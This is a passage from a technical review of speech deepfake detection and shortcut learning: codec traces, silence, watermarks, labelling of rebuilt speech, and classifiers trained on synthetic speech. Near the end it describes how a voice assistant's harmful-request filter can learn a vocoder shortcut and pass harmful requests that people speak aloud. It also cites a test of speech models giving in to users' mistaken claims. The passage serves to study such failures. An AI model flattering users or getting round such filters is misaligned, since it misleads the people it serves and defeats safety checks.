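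|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019, original | 0.34% | 1.13% |
| ASVspoof 2019, encoded | 6.92% | 5.15% |
| In-the-Wild, original | 8.28% | 18.04% |
| In-the-Wild, encoded | 23.53% | 23.44% |
| Fake-or-Real, original | 11.35% | 2.24% |
| Fake-or-Real, encoded | 41.93% | 9.82% |

Almost all the improvement on encoded speech came from Fake-or-Real. On In-the-Wild, the error hardly changed on encoded clips and more than doubled on the original clips. The baseline lacks both the encoded copies and the consistency loss, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

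Ignoring codec traces can also make codec-based fakes harder to catch. On the generated speech in CodecFake+, the EER was 31.28% for the full version, 21.81% for the baseline and 3.67% for XLS-R-2B, the detector whose performance encoded real speech hurt most. On Xiao and colleagues' dataset, the full version beat the baseline, with 23.09% against 29.39%, but XLS-R-2B reached 3.64%.

Kim and colleagues added small trainable layers to the DAC codec, increasing its size by 1.75%, and trained them to preserve both the sound and the evidence that AASIST uses to tell real from synthetic speech. At 0.5 kbit/s, AASIST's EER fell from 63.47% to 13.66%. RawNet2's fell from 25.74% to 13.20%, even though RawNet2 was not used in the training. The sound quality was about the same as when they trained the layers for quality alone.

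This would help only if codec developers adopted it, and Kim and colleagues trained and tested it on the same collection of speech. A codec that affects detectors less could also appeal to someone building a text-to-speech system to deceive people, but Kim and colleagues did not test it as the last stage of such a system.

### When the trace is still good evidence

The trace left by a neural codec or vocoder is still good evidence of a fake at a bank whose genuine calls never pass through either. As more genuine calls do, the evidence weakens, and it weakens faster when fakes are rare.

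Suppose that 1% of the bank's calls are fake, and that a detector flags every call with a vocoder trace and no others. If all the fakes carry the trace, the share of flagged calls that are fake depends on how many genuine calls also carry it:

| Genuine calls with the trace | Flagged calls that are fake |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% |

Even at 1%, a flag could justify asking the caller another security question, though not blocking the account. A podcast platform, where many creators may use speech enhancement, could already be in a much worse position than the bank. In a court case or other setting where people have a motive to discredit genuine recordings, they can add the trace themselves, so general usage figures are a poor guide to the risk.

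### Whether to label rebuilt speech real or synthetic

Researchers disagree about how to label resynthesised speech. Several datasets are named CodecFake, and all of them label real recordings rebuilt by codecs as "synthetic". The original, from 2024, used 15 codec models, and its test data included speech from three generation systems built on EnCodec. A second dataset from the same year used 14 codec models. CodecFake+ expands the original.

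Chen and colleagues, who made CodecFake+, defend labelling real speech rebuilt by a codec as fake because developers keep most codec-based generation systems private, and rebuilt speech can stand in for their output. They accept that other purposes may require a different label. ASVspoof 5, for example, uses EnCodec as ordinary compression for both real and synthetic clips in its evaluation data.

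Cuccovillo and colleagues take the opposite view. They want researchers to encode real training speech with the same vocoders used to make the fakes and still label it "natural". Zhu and colleagues also count rebuilt speech as real, because the words and the voice haven't changed.

King (2026) similarly argues in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* that identifying a codec, as Moussa and colleagues' classifier does, is useful in forensics but doesn't directly reveal a fake, because genuine internet calls may pass through a neural codec. King also takes the success of CodecFake-trained detectors on generated speech as confirmation that they rely on codec artefacts instead of flaws in the speech itself. This explanation is likely but not certain, since codecs and generation systems could share some flaws.

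Xiao and colleagues tried both labels. During training, they replaced half of the real clips with versions rebuilt by one codec, and either kept the label "real" or changed it to "synthetic". These are the EERs of their XLS-R detector with AASIST, tested on generated speech and either original or codec-rebuilt real clips:

| Codec added in training | Label | Original real clips in the test | Rebuilt real clips in the test |
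|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.67% | 22.06% |
| EnCodec | Real | 10.97% | 14.96% |
| EnCodec | Synthetic | 12.43% | 27.43% |
| Mimi | Real | 8.67% | 11.29% |
| Mimi | Synthetic | 11.50% | 26.97% |
| DAC | Real | 7.86% | 13.37% |
| DAC | Synthetic | 15.98% | 30.60% |
| XCodec2 | Real | 12.68% | 21.73% |
| XCodec2 | Synthetic | 11.25% | 21.33% |

For EnCodec, Mimi and DAC, the label "real" gave lower errors than the label "synthetic" in both tests. This is expected in the test with rebuilt real clips, since that test also counts them as real. It is more surprising in the test where all the real clips were originals.

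The results for XCodec2 suggest an explanation. The training data already contained fakes made with the decoders of the other three codecs, so adding real speech passed through one of those codecs put its trace under both labels and made the trace a poor shortcut. The training data had no XCodec2 fakes, so adding real XCodec2 speech made that trace a sign of real speech. The detector's EER on Llasa, a text-to-speech system that uses XCodec2, rose from 23.75% to 30.93%. When the added speech was labelled "synthetic" instead, the EER fell to 20.50%.

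This may also be why the label "synthetic" works for CodecFake+, whose training data contains no generated speech. The same label makes the confound worse once a training set contains fakes from a given codec.

Xiao and colleagues reach a somewhat different conclusion, recommending the label "real" for speech rebuilt by codecs designed for compression and "synthetic" for speech rebuilt by codecs designed for speech generation. Their main evidence comes from tests on CSM, a text-to-speech system that uses Mimi. With one detector, labelling Mimi-rebuilt speech "real" raised the EER on CSM from 7.50% to 14.25%, while labelling it "synthetic" lowered the EER to 6.17%. But their second detector did slightly worse on CSM with the "synthetic" label than when trained without Mimi-rebuilt speech. For both detectors, labelling Mimi-rebuilt speech "real" reduced the average error across all systems.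 Which codecs appear among the fakes in training seems to matter at least as much as a codec's purpose.

Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Real*, avoid the choice by giving each clip two labels, one for whether the speech came from a person and one for whether a tool has processed it. They processed real and synthetic clips with a tool that makes voices breathy or creaky and with a restoration model called Sidon. They trained a detector to sort clips into the four possible combinations of labels.

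The detector was much better at identifying whether a clip had been processed than whether its speech was real or synthetic. On ASVspoof 5 clips processed with the voice-quality tool, its EER was 0.01% for processing and 13.08% for origin. In one training run, it misclassified 106 of 2,000 unprocessed real clips and 683 of 2,000 processed real clips as synthetic. Labelling processing and origin separately makes this kind of error easier to see but doesn't prevent it.

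Training on one tool also didn't prepare the detectors for another. After training with the voice-quality tool, they classified as real only about 10% of the genuine clips that Sidon had restored. This rose to more than 80% when Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues added Sidon clips to the training data. When the voice-quality tool had changed only 10% of the speech in a clip, the EER for detecting the processing was 47% or more, close to chance.

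## Recording and processing differences that accompany the vocoder

Synthetic clips usually differ from real ones in several ways besides the vocoder. Suppose a dataset combines interviews from a video site with sentences from a text-to-speech program. The interviews begin with half a second of room noise, vary in loudness and have been compressed as MP3s. The generated sentences begin on the first word, all peak at the same level and contain nothing above 8,000 Hz. Only the generated sentences passed through a vocoder, so a detector that learned any one of these differences would appear to have learned the traces a vocoder leaves.

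| Property | How the difference arises | What a detector could use | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | Vocoders often work at a lower sampling rate than recording equipment | An empty or weak band at the top of the spectrum | Apply the same low-pass filter to all clips |
| Silence | Microphones record before and after the speech, while many synthesis systems don't generate these pauses | The length and texture of the pauses | Trim the training and test clips separately |
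| Duration | The input text sets the length of a generated clip | The amount of padding or repetition | Train a classifier on length alone |
| Loudness | Synthesis software often scales its output to a fixed peak | The level, or the gap between loud and quiet parts | Give every clip a random volume |
| File compression | Real and synthetic clips come from different sources | Coding noise and missing high frequencies | Compress both classes with the same settings |
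| Watermark | Some generators mark all their output | The mark itself | Mark both classes or neither |

### How a shortcut differs from domain shift

Rubio and colleagues define a confounded shortcut using a graphical model, a diagram in which arrows lead from causes to effects. It starts with $M$, the mechanism that produced the speech, either a human vocal tract or a synthesis system. $M$ determines the label $S$ and leaves marks in the waveform, some inherent in synthesis ($Z$) and others accidents of a particular pipeline ($C_d$), such as short pauses or a fixed peak level. The waveform is also affected by factors unrelated to $M$, such as a telephone line ($C_i$).

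Ideally, the detector's internal representation $\hat{Z}$ depends only on $Z$:

$$\hat{Z} \perp (C_d, C_i) \mid Z$$

So once $Z$ is known, the length of the pauses or the type of telephone line gives no further information about $\hat{Z}$.

Domain shift occurs when $C_i$ changes between training and use, for example from studio recordings to phone calls. It makes almost any detector worse. $C_d$ can predict the label in training because a dataset contains only a few synthesis systems. When $C_d$ changes, only detectors that learned it as a shortcut fail.

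One can therefore compare detectors that were trained differently, as Rubio and colleagues did with two XLS-R detectors. One of them had trained on clips with trimmed silence, among other alterations. GSM telephone coding raised the two detectors' error costs by similar proportions (81% and 68%), which is consistent with domain shift, but adding silence affected them very differently.

Whether a property belongs to $C_d$ or $C_i$ depends on the dataset. MP3 compression is part of $C_i$ if it affects both classes alike. But in the interview example, it predicts the label as well as any incidental artifact of the synthesis pipeline does.

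### Biasing the data on purpose

To find out which cues a detector can learn, Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023), in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, planted cues in ASVspoof 2019. They altered every training clip of one class and left the other class alone. In the test, they altered either the same class or the other one. The table shows the results for a simple statistical classifier, which had an EER of 7.92% on the original data:

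| Alteration | Same class altered in the test | Other class altered in the test |
|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 0.00% | 97.85–99.99% |
| White noise | 0.00–0.01% | 99.98–99.99% |
| Pauses set to zero | 0.57–2.40% | 81.67–90.53% |
| Telephone-style (µ-law) coding | 0.38–0.41% | 78.79–82.02% |
| Random change of loudness | 7.61–7.83% | 8.44–9.00% |

Where the EER is near 100%, the cue almost completely reversed the classifier's scores. Compression was a reliable cue even though its strength varied, with MP3 bitrates between 16 and 256 kbit/s. Shim and colleagues saved all the clips in the same file format afterwards, so the cue must have been in the sound.

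Loudness was a weak cue here, perhaps because the new levels were random and overlapped with the original ones. Software that scales every clip to the same peak would leave a more regular cue. Neural networks may also be more sensitive to loudness. The study reports identical EERs for its two neural detectors, probably by mistake, but at least one detector's EER rose from 1.39% to more than 20% when a different class was altered.

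These results show what a detector can learn from a cue that predicts the label perfectly, but not which cues detectors learn from unaltered datasets. *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes* (Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds an observational analysis of classifier scores to the framework.

Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, trained three detectors with WavLM encoders on ASVspoof 5, then altered only the test clips. They turned down the loudest parts and raised the overall volume, as a podcast producer might. With the thresholds unchanged, false alarms on real speech roughly doubled, from 4–5% to 8–12%, while the share of missed fakes hardly changed. The detectors also flagged many heavily compressed real clips as synthetic, and their most confident errors often involved heavy file compression.

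### Bandwidth and duration

If a vocoder generates audio at 16,000 samples a second and the real recordings were sampled at 48,000, only the real clips can contain anything above 8,000 Hz, so a detector can separate the classes perfectly using that band alone. Converting everything to 16,000 samples a second removes that band, but the conversion filter may also weaken frequencies just below 8,000 Hz in the real clips. A stricter test applies the same low-pass filter, for example at 7,000 Hz, to both classes.

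Wang and Yamagishi's comparison of vocoders at 16,000 and 24,000 samples a second suggests that changing the sampling rate can change the vocoder's errors as well as the bandwidth. When both change, bandwidth differences are hard to separate from the vocoder's trace, even after resampling.

In Rubio and colleagues' tests on ASVspoof 2019, removing everything between 5 and 8 kHz from all clips barely changed the error of an XLS-R detector. That detector evidently didn't depend on the upper band, but others might. *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* (2026) reports that the encoder, rather than the classifier after it, determines which frequencies a detector relies on. ASVspoof 2019 also has no HiFi-GAN-type vocoder, so the test can't show whether detectors use the tone that HiFi-GAN can leave at 5,512.5 Hz.

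Duration matters because many detectors accept only clips of a fixed length, often about four seconds. Software pads shorter clips with zeros or repeats them, and a detector could use the amount of padding. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, tested this with WavLM. They could predict a clip's length within the four-second window from each layer's features, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.88, where 1 is perfect. But a classifier that knew only the amount of padding had an EER between 41.6% and 48.9%. A detector could therefore easily measure duration in these datasets but would gain little from it, so duration fails the first condition for a shortcut, that the property must predict the label.

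Padding can also change the features computed from the speech itself. The version of WavLM in this study rescales its early features using averages over the whole clip, including the padding. Adding zeros to randomly chosen training clips changed the fourth layer's features for the speech by an average of 31%. A classifier may therefore receive different features for two clips from the same vocoder merely because one is shorter.

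### Watermarks

A watermark is a faint signal that identifies a clip as synthetic. The text-to-speech system Chatterbox adds one called PerTh to everything it generates. A dataset of Chatterbox speech and ordinary recordings therefore has a watermark only in the synthetic class.

Müller and Debus (2026), in *The Watermark Shortcut*, trained two AASIST detectors on ASVspoof 2019. One used the original clips, and the other used the same clips with PerTh added to all the fakes. They trimmed the silence to remove that cue. A third detector trained on marked and unmarked copies of every clip, both real and synthetic. These are the EERs:

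| Test | No watermarks in training | Only fakes marked | Half of each class marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019, fakes marked | 10.7% | 0.7% | – |
| ASVspoof 2019, real clips marked | 16.4% | 74.6% | – |
| ASVspoof 2021, no watermarks | 14.3% | 23.0% | 14.6% |
| In-the-Wild, no watermarks | 18.7% | 27.4% | 17.4% |

The detector trained with watermarked fakes scored very well when the test data had the same pattern. With its threshold unchanged, it flagged 58% of watermarked real clips as fake, compared with 0.3% for the detector trained without watermarks. It also missed many more unwatermarked fakes. Two other detector architectures behaved the same way.

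*The Impact of Audio Watermarking on Audio Anti-Spoofing Countermeasures* (2025) had already found that watermarks raise error rates, but it treats them as a domain shift. Domain shift accounts for only a small part of the effect here, since the first column of the table shows that results changed far less for the detector trained without watermarks.

Watermarking half of each class largely solved the problem. Performance on new data recovered, and adding a watermark to real speech changed the false alarm rate by less than one percentage point. The third detector could presumably still detect the watermark, but the watermark no longer predicted the label.

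A commercial detector seems to have learned the same shortcut. When Müller and Debus tested it on 100 real English clips, it flagged 4% as fake without a watermark and 13% with the PerTh watermark. The vendor confirmed that its training data contained a lot of speech with this watermark. The detector still caught nearly all fakes without a watermark, so it must also have learned other cues, which means a good detection rate can hide a shortcut that causes false alarms.

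A detector that recognises Chatterbox speech may have learned to recognise its watermark, so anyone studying Chatterbox's vocoder should turn off the watermark first.

### Silence in the ASVspoof data

In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021), Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues trained a small network only on the length of the silence before the speech in each clip. Its EER on ASVspoof 2019 was 15.1%. They also tested an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, whose EER rose from 7.35% to 35.32% when they trimmed the silence from the test clips. They explain that text-to-speech systems generate little silence at either end of a clip because developers usually trim the training recordings, since pauses of arbitrary length make training harder.

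*The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that real clips in ASVspoof 2019 are on average about 40% silence. Most text-to-speech clips contain much less, while voice conversion keeps most of the pauses from the source recording. The difference comes partly from incidental choices developers make when setting up a system. For example, Tacotron 2 speech has unusually little silence in ASVspoof 2019 but about as much as real speech in another dataset.

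The difference in leading silence between real and fake clips can reverse from one dataset to another. Elabid and Arar measured a median leading silence of 0.77 seconds for real clips and 0.05 seconds for fakes in the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation data. On In-the-Wild, the medians were 0.00 seconds for real clips and 0.24 seconds for fakes.

They also trained and tested a classifier with every combination of original and trimmed clips, using features from WavLM's fourth layer:

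| Training clips | Test clips | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 1.48% | 18.26% |
| Original | Trimmed | 7.75% | 17.63% |
| Trimmed | Original | 5.37% | 16.93% |
| Trimmed | Trimmed | 5.99% | 15.08% |

On ASVspoof, trimming silence from the test clips raised the EER by more than six points for the classifier trained on original clips, but by less than one point for the classifier trained on trimmed clips. The first classifier therefore relied on silence. On In-the-Wild, trimming all the clips seems to have helped, although the data contain too few speakers to be sure for the fourth layer.

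Trimming silence doesn't remove the cue completely. A classifier that used only the silence left after trimming still had an EER of about 33% to 36% on ASVspoof. Stricter trimming may remove quiet speech, and at the strictest setting it removed more than half of a typical real clip.

### Controlled changes by Rubio and colleagues

To look for shortcuts, Rubio and colleagues first measured eleven properties of each clip and compared them between the real and synthetic classes. Measures of silence separated the classes well in ASVspoof 2019 but hardly at all in the ASVspoof 5 evaluation data, which the organisers had trimmed. The ASVspoof 5 training data still contain the imbalance, so adding them to a training set made the imbalance worse.

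They then altered the test clips without changing the detectors' thresholds. Adding four seconds of silence before each fake raised one detector's error cost more than sixtyfold. Such a large multiple is partly due to the detector's tiny original cost of 0.004. Converting the study's relative figures into costs gives a clearer comparison, where 0 is perfect:

| Change to ASVspoof 2019 test clips | Ordinary training | Training with trimmed silence |
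|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0.20 |
| Silence after each fake | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Silence before each fake | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 0–2 kHz removed from all clips | 0.14 | 1.83 |

The detectors accept only about four seconds of sound, so adding four seconds of silence at the start may leave almost none of the speech. Adding silence after the speech is a better test. It still raised the ordinary detector's detection cost from 0.004 to 0.18, which is strong evidence that the detector relied on silence.

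The second detector's cost rose less than the ordinary detector's, but it did rise, although Rubio and colleagues conclude that the second detector was fully independent of this cue. Its cost was also higher than the ordinary detector's in every row. The second detector was also trained with added noise, echoes and simulated telephone coding, so trimming may not explain the whole difference between the two.

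Rubio and colleagues' finding that silence is the dominant shortcut also depends on how one interprets the last row. Removing low frequencies hurt the second detector more than adding silence did, and the same was true of a third detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 and ASVspoof 5 together. They attribute this to the loss of genuine evidence of synthesis, which is plausible because much of the energy in speech is below 2 kHz. They also assume that pauses contain almost no such evidence.

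### Whether silence is part of the vocoder trace

That assumption is doubtful because fixed tones and missing detail may be easiest to detect where no voice covers them. *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) lists broken phase and anomalies in the faint background sound during pauses among the artifacts of synthesis. Müller and colleagues also consider the texture of silence a legitimate cue for a detector, and object only to the use of its length.

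The length of the silence is mostly an alternative to the vocoder as an explanation for differences in detection. In Elabid and Arar's tests, A10 and A11 were two of the three ASVspoof systems that became hardest to detect after silence was trimmed. Both use Tacotron 2, but A10 uses the neural vocoder WaveRNN and A11 uses the older Griffin-Lim method. Their shared acoustic model explains their lack of silence better than their vocoders do.

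The texture of silence is more likely to come from the vocoder. Zhang and colleagues found that pauses differ with the method that generated the waveform. For example, pauses in text-to-speech clips made with the WORLD vocoder lack the faint noise of a real recording. When they masked either the silence or the speech, the amount of silence mattered most for detecting text-to-speech, and the texture of silence mattered most for detecting voice conversion.

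Wang and Yamagishi's detectors could not have learned to use the length of pauses, because they were trained on vocoded speech. But trimming the ASVspoof 2019 test clips more than doubled the EER of the best basic version. That detector had probably learned what the silence sounded like, although shorter clips also leave less speech to analyse. Pause length could still have helped in the test, because longer pauses in the real clips gave the detector more natural silence to recognise.

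A detector can be sensitive to the texture of pauses without needing it to detect fakes. Staněk and colleagues replaced most of the information in the pauses with the average features of real silence, keeping the length the same. At its original threshold, their AASIST detector then accepted 99.99% of fakes as real, but its EER rose only from 4.06% to 5.08%. The change made all clips seem more real, but the speech still contained enough evidence to tell most fake clips from real ones. A second detector accepted 47% of fakes, and the third was hardly affected.

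A stronger test would swap the pauses between real recordings and versions of them rebuilt by a vocoder. If a detector flags real speech with rebuilt pauses but accepts rebuilt speech with the original pauses, it is using traces the vocoder left in the pauses. Researchers would also need to swap pauses between two copies of the same real recording, to check that the detector isn't responding to the cuts.

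Researchers could test pause length separately by extending the pauses in a generated clip with that clip's own silence. If the clip then scores as more real, the detector is using pause length, because the texture of the silence hasn't changed.

In generated speech, an acoustic model may also predict unnatural features for a pause before the vocoder processes them. To check for this, researchers could give the vocoder features from real pauses and generated features for the speech. If the detector still classifies the pauses as synthetic, the vocoder is the likelier source.

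How much a detector relies on pauses may depend on the synthesis system as well as the detector. *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (Taylor, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each speech sound and pause contributed to a WavLM detector's decisions on ASVspoof 5. The contribution of pauses differed significantly between the sixteen kinds of synthetic speech in the test.

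## Classifiers for other tasks trained on synthetic speech

Developers also train and test models on synthetic speech for tasks other than detecting fakes, such as recognising words or filtering harmful requests. Synthetic speech is cheap to produce and can supply sentences that few people would agree to record. But it contains the same traces of the synthesis system as fake speech does, and a classifier for another task can learn them too.

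### A filter for harmful requests

Suppose a developer wants to block harmful spoken requests to a voice assistant. Recordings of people asking how to build a weapon are scarce, so the developer generates 1,000 harmful requests with a text-to-speech system that uses HiFi-GAN. The 1,000 harmless requests are recordings of real users. A filter that only detects HiFi-GAN's trace gets a perfect score on held-out clips from this dataset, but it ignores what anyone asks for:

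| Speaker | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Accepts | Accepts |
| System with HiFi-GAN | Blocks | Blocks |

Once deployed, the filter would accept every harmful request that a person speaks aloud. It would also block harmless requests, such as a question about the weather, from someone with a speech impairment whose communication device uses HiFi-GAN.

Generating the harmless requests with a second system doesn't help if that system has a different vocoder. Classifiers can tell familiar vocoders apart almost perfectly, so the filter could learn which vocoder goes with which class. Its training would then not determine how it classifies human speech.

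In both versions, the vocoder predicts the class, so the filter can use it as a shortcut. The developer can remove this shortcut by generating both classes with the same system. But all the training speech is then synthetic, and human speech may differ from it in ways that affect the filter.

A mismatch between synthetic and human speech is often easier to repair than a vocoder confound. Suppose a filter trained only on synthetic speech blocks every request that scores above 2. On synthetic speech, its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for harmless requests and 4 for harmful ones, so it misclassifies 2.3% of each class. If all scores are 1.5 lower on human speech, the filter misses 31% of harmful requests from people, but lowering the threshold to 0.5 brings both error rates back to 2.3%. Changing the threshold can't fix a filter that learned only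 to detect traces of the vocoder, because it gives harmful and harmless requests from people the same scores.

### Keyword spotting

A keyword spotter is a small model that listens for a phrase such as "Hey Google". Park, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial training of Keyword Spotting to Minimize TTS Data Overfitting*, trained one at Google on these clips:

| | With the keyword | Without it |
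|---|---|---|
| Real | 3.8 million | 14.1 million |
| Synthetic, from two systems | 7.5 million | 5.1 million |

A simple linear classifier trained on the activations in the keyword spotter's hidden layers could tell real from synthetic speech with 98.1% accuracy. The spotter's input describes each short frame of sound with only 40 energy values, which omit phase and blur narrow tones, so the difference probably lies in broader properties of the speech. The result shows that the hidden layers encoded whether speech was synthetic, but it doesn't show that the spotter used this information to find keywords.

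Park and colleagues then varied how often training drew on the real keyword recordings. They also tried adversarial training, which penalises the spotter when the linear classifier can tell real from synthetic speech, and so pushes the spotter to discard the differences between them. The table shows how many real keywords the spotter missed at about one false activation every 7.5 hours. The last column averages the results for four strengths of the penalty.

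| Real keyword recordings used | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.11% | 16.99% |
| 1% | 6.83% | 6.63% |
| 5% | 3.51% | 3.77% |
| 20% | 2.38% | 2.26% |
| 100% | 1.81% | 1.62% |

In the first row, no real clip in training contained the keyword. The spotter could have learned the shortcut that real speech never contains it. There was also a mismatch, because the spotter learned the keyword only from synthetic speech but has to detect it in real speech. Either problem would make it miss the keyword when a real person says it.

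Adversarial training should weaken the shortcut, but it reduced misses by only 6%, while using 1% of the real keyword recordings reduced them by 62%. The mismatch therefore looks like the larger problem, unless the adversarial penalty failed to hide the difference between real and synthetic speech. The penalty may also have made the spotter worse at detecting the keyword. About 60% of the synthetic clips contained the keyword and none of the real ones did, so evidence of the keyword helped identify a clip as synthetic, and the penalty gave the spotter an incentive to discard it.

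Training the spotter without any real speech could help separate the two explanations. If it then missed fewer real keywords, the original spotter must have learned the shortcut from the real clips without the keyword. Park and colleagues kept those clips in the training data throughout.

### Harmful speech and emotion

*Beyond Content* (Ba, Yi and colleagues, 2026) presents ToxiAlert-Bench, a dataset that resembles the voice assistant example. The dataset combines 19,745 clips from eight collections of human speech with 12,816 clips from a single text-to-speech engine, DubbingX. A language model wrote sentences that are harmless as text, and the researchers picked DubbingX characters likely to make them sound frightening, sexual or otherwise toxic. Two experts then labelled every clip, so some synthetic clips may have been labelled safe. Even so, DubbingX's trace probably correlates with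 the toxic labels.

Among clips that were toxic only in their delivery, Ba and colleagues' detector correctly classified 91.6% of the sarcastic ones, 97.6% of the frightening ones and 98.1% of the sexual ones. Some of this success could come from recognising DubbingX, and the main results don't separate human from synthetic clips.

A test on DeToxy-B, a collection of human speech, shows that the detector learned something besides DubbingX's trace. A detector that responded only to that trace would label every DeToxy-B clip safe, but a version that sorts clips into toxic and safe identified 80.9% of the toxic ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes, was 72.3%, so it correctly labeled only about 64% of the safe clips. However, DeToxy-B defines toxicity by the words alone, so this test can't show whether the high scores for delivery are genuine.

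Other researchers have avoided the shortcut by using one synthesis system for both classes. *An Investigation Into Explainable Audio Hate Speech Detection* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used FastSpeech and HiFi-GAN to generate both the hateful and the normal training clips. Ten people also recorded the 300 test sentences so that the researchers could check for a mismatch between synthetic and human speech. A classifier that works directly on the audio had an accuracy of 71.0% on the synthetic versions and 71.4% on the human ones.

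When locating hateful words, the classifier found 28.0% of the hateful 10-millisecond frames in human speech, compared with 43.7% in synthetic speech, but more of the frames it marked were correct (56.9% against 43.0%). This would be expected if human speech received lower scores overall, so a lower threshold might recover much of the loss. The volunteers read their sentences in quiet rooms, so the mismatch could be worse for spontaneous speech or poor microphones.

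Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) also used a single system, Kokoro, for both classes when they trained the audio version of *OMNIGUARD*, a filter for harmful prompts. The filter classifies a speech language model's internal features, taken from a layer where those of a clip and its transcript are similar. Using this layer may suppress the vocoder's trace, since a transcript has none. The filter's accuracy was 93.1%, but Kokoro also generated the speech for five of the seven test sets, so this figure is weak evidence of how well the filter works on human speech.

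In emotion recognition, developers often add synthetic clips because acted or labelled emotional speech is scarce. *Generative Emotional AI for Speech Emotion Recognition* (Shahid, Latif and Qadir, 2023) reports gains on several datasets from speech made with a Tacotron-based model and the vocoder WaveRNN. *A Preliminary Study on Augmenting Speech Emotion Recognition using a Diffusion Model* (Malik, Latif and colleagues, 2023) reports larger gains with a diffusion model than with GANs. If developers generate speech only for rare emotions, such as disgust, the classifier can learn to treat traces of the synthesis system as a sign of disgust.

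### How much of the mismatch comes from the vocoder

Few studies of these other tasks isolate the vocoder from the rest of the synthesis system. Two that do are from the same group and concern speech recognition. The usual measure there is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

For *On the Effect of Purely Synthetic Training Data* (Hilmes, Rossenbach and Schlüter, 2024), the group trained three kinds of recogniser on about 100 hours of audiobooks. They then replaced the recordings with versions rebuilt by the Griffin-Lim method, and finally with speech generated from the same text. These are the word error rates on real speech, using the harder of two test sets and training clips without long silences:

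| Training speech | Older statistical recogniser | Hybrid with a neural network | End-to-end neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 28.0% | 15.5% | 20.3% |
| Real, rebuilt by Griffin-Lim | 28.8% | 16.1% | 20.1% |
| Generated, with Griffin-Lim | 32.2% | 26.2% | 37.6% |

The vocoder accounts for almost none of the increase in the two neural recognisers' error. When Hilmes and colleagues doubled the width of the acoustic model's layers and kept the same vocoder, the end-to-end recogniser's error fell from 37.6% to 30.5%. The vocoder did cause more than half of a small increase in the older recogniser's error on the easier test set, which rose from 8.7% to 9.5% with rebuilt speech and to 10.0% with generated speech.

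Rhythm seems to matter much more. In *On the Relevance of Phoneme Duration Variability of Synthesized Training Data* (Rossenbach, Hilmes and Schlüter, 2023), the acoustic model produced phonemes that were too short and too uniform in length. Giving it the durations from the real recordings lowered the end-to-end recogniser's error from 15.3% to 11.2% on easy speech and from 39.4% to 33.1% on hard speech. This closed over half of the gap to training on real speech for easy speech and about a third for hard speech.

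Griffin-Lim sounds bad to people mainly because it gets the phase wrong. The end-to-end recogniser receives only mel spectrograms, which omit phase, so most of these errors don't affect it. A classifier that works on the raw waveform could be more sensitive to them. Neither study tried a neural vocoder, which might change the spectrogram energies as well as the phase.

Other studies measure the mismatch for whole synthesis systems. *Using Speech Synthesis to Train End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding Models* (2019) reports 99.1% accuracy on spoken commands after training on real speech and 94.9% after training on synthetic speech. Three real speakers were more useful for training than 22 synthetic ones. The gap remained with newer synthesis in *Enhancing Synthetic Training Data for Speech Commands* (2024), where a small classifier scored above 98% after training on real speech and 89–90%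 after training on speech from XTTS v2.

### Tests that use synthetic speech

Synthetic speech in a test set can also give misleading results, even for a model trained on real speech. In *Synthetic Twins*, Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) used three speech synthesis engines to generate the sentences from 507 Turkish recordings, then ran 19 speech recognisers on the real and synthetic versions. They rate a synthetic set by the number of randomly chosen real recordings that would estimate the real error rate equally well. By this measure, the 507 real recordings are equivalent to 309 randomly chosen ones, because the researchers did not pick them at random.

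| Engine | Error gap, built-in voice | Worth | Error gap, cloned voice and real channel | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XTTS-v2 | 5.3 points | 10 | 4.9 points | 22 |
| Chatterbox | 2.5 points | 66 | 1.9 points | 70 |
| VoxCPM2 | 13.4 points | 2 | 6.5 points | 8 |

The choice of engine mattered more than imitating the original speaker, microphone and background noise. Speech from VoxCPM2 was much easier to recognise than real speech, yet this engine was the best at reproducing which sentences were hard. Comparisons between recognisers were more robust. With the built-in voices, roughly 89% to 95% of recogniser pairs ranked in the same order as on real speech. The engines differ in both their acoustic models and how they produce the waveform, so these results don't show which part caused the differences.

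A recogniser can have a low error rate on synthetic speech because it was trained on synthetic speech or because that speech is easier to recognise. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), a recogniser trained on synthetic child speech had a word error rate of 2.1% on synthetic speech and 16.4% on real children's speech. Part of that gap comes from the mismatch between the synthetic training data and real speech. But a recogniser trained only on real children's speech also had a lower error rate on synthetic speech (4.4%) than on real speech (8.8%), so the synthetic speech was probably easier to recognise.

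Tests of speech language models often use synthetic speech for their questions too. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), which studies whether such models give in to a user's mistaken claims, compared results on 100 maths questions read by a synthetic voice and by three people. GPT-4o-Mini-Audio-Preview answered 95.0% correctly with the synthetic voice and 95.7% with the human ones, and Qwen2-Audio answered 47% and 49%. The largest difference, on one measure of sycophancy, was about six points. Using one voice for every condition also prevents a confound. If a safety test used one speech engine for harmful prompts and another for harmless ones, a difference in refusals might be caused by the voice.

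### Which remedy fits which problem

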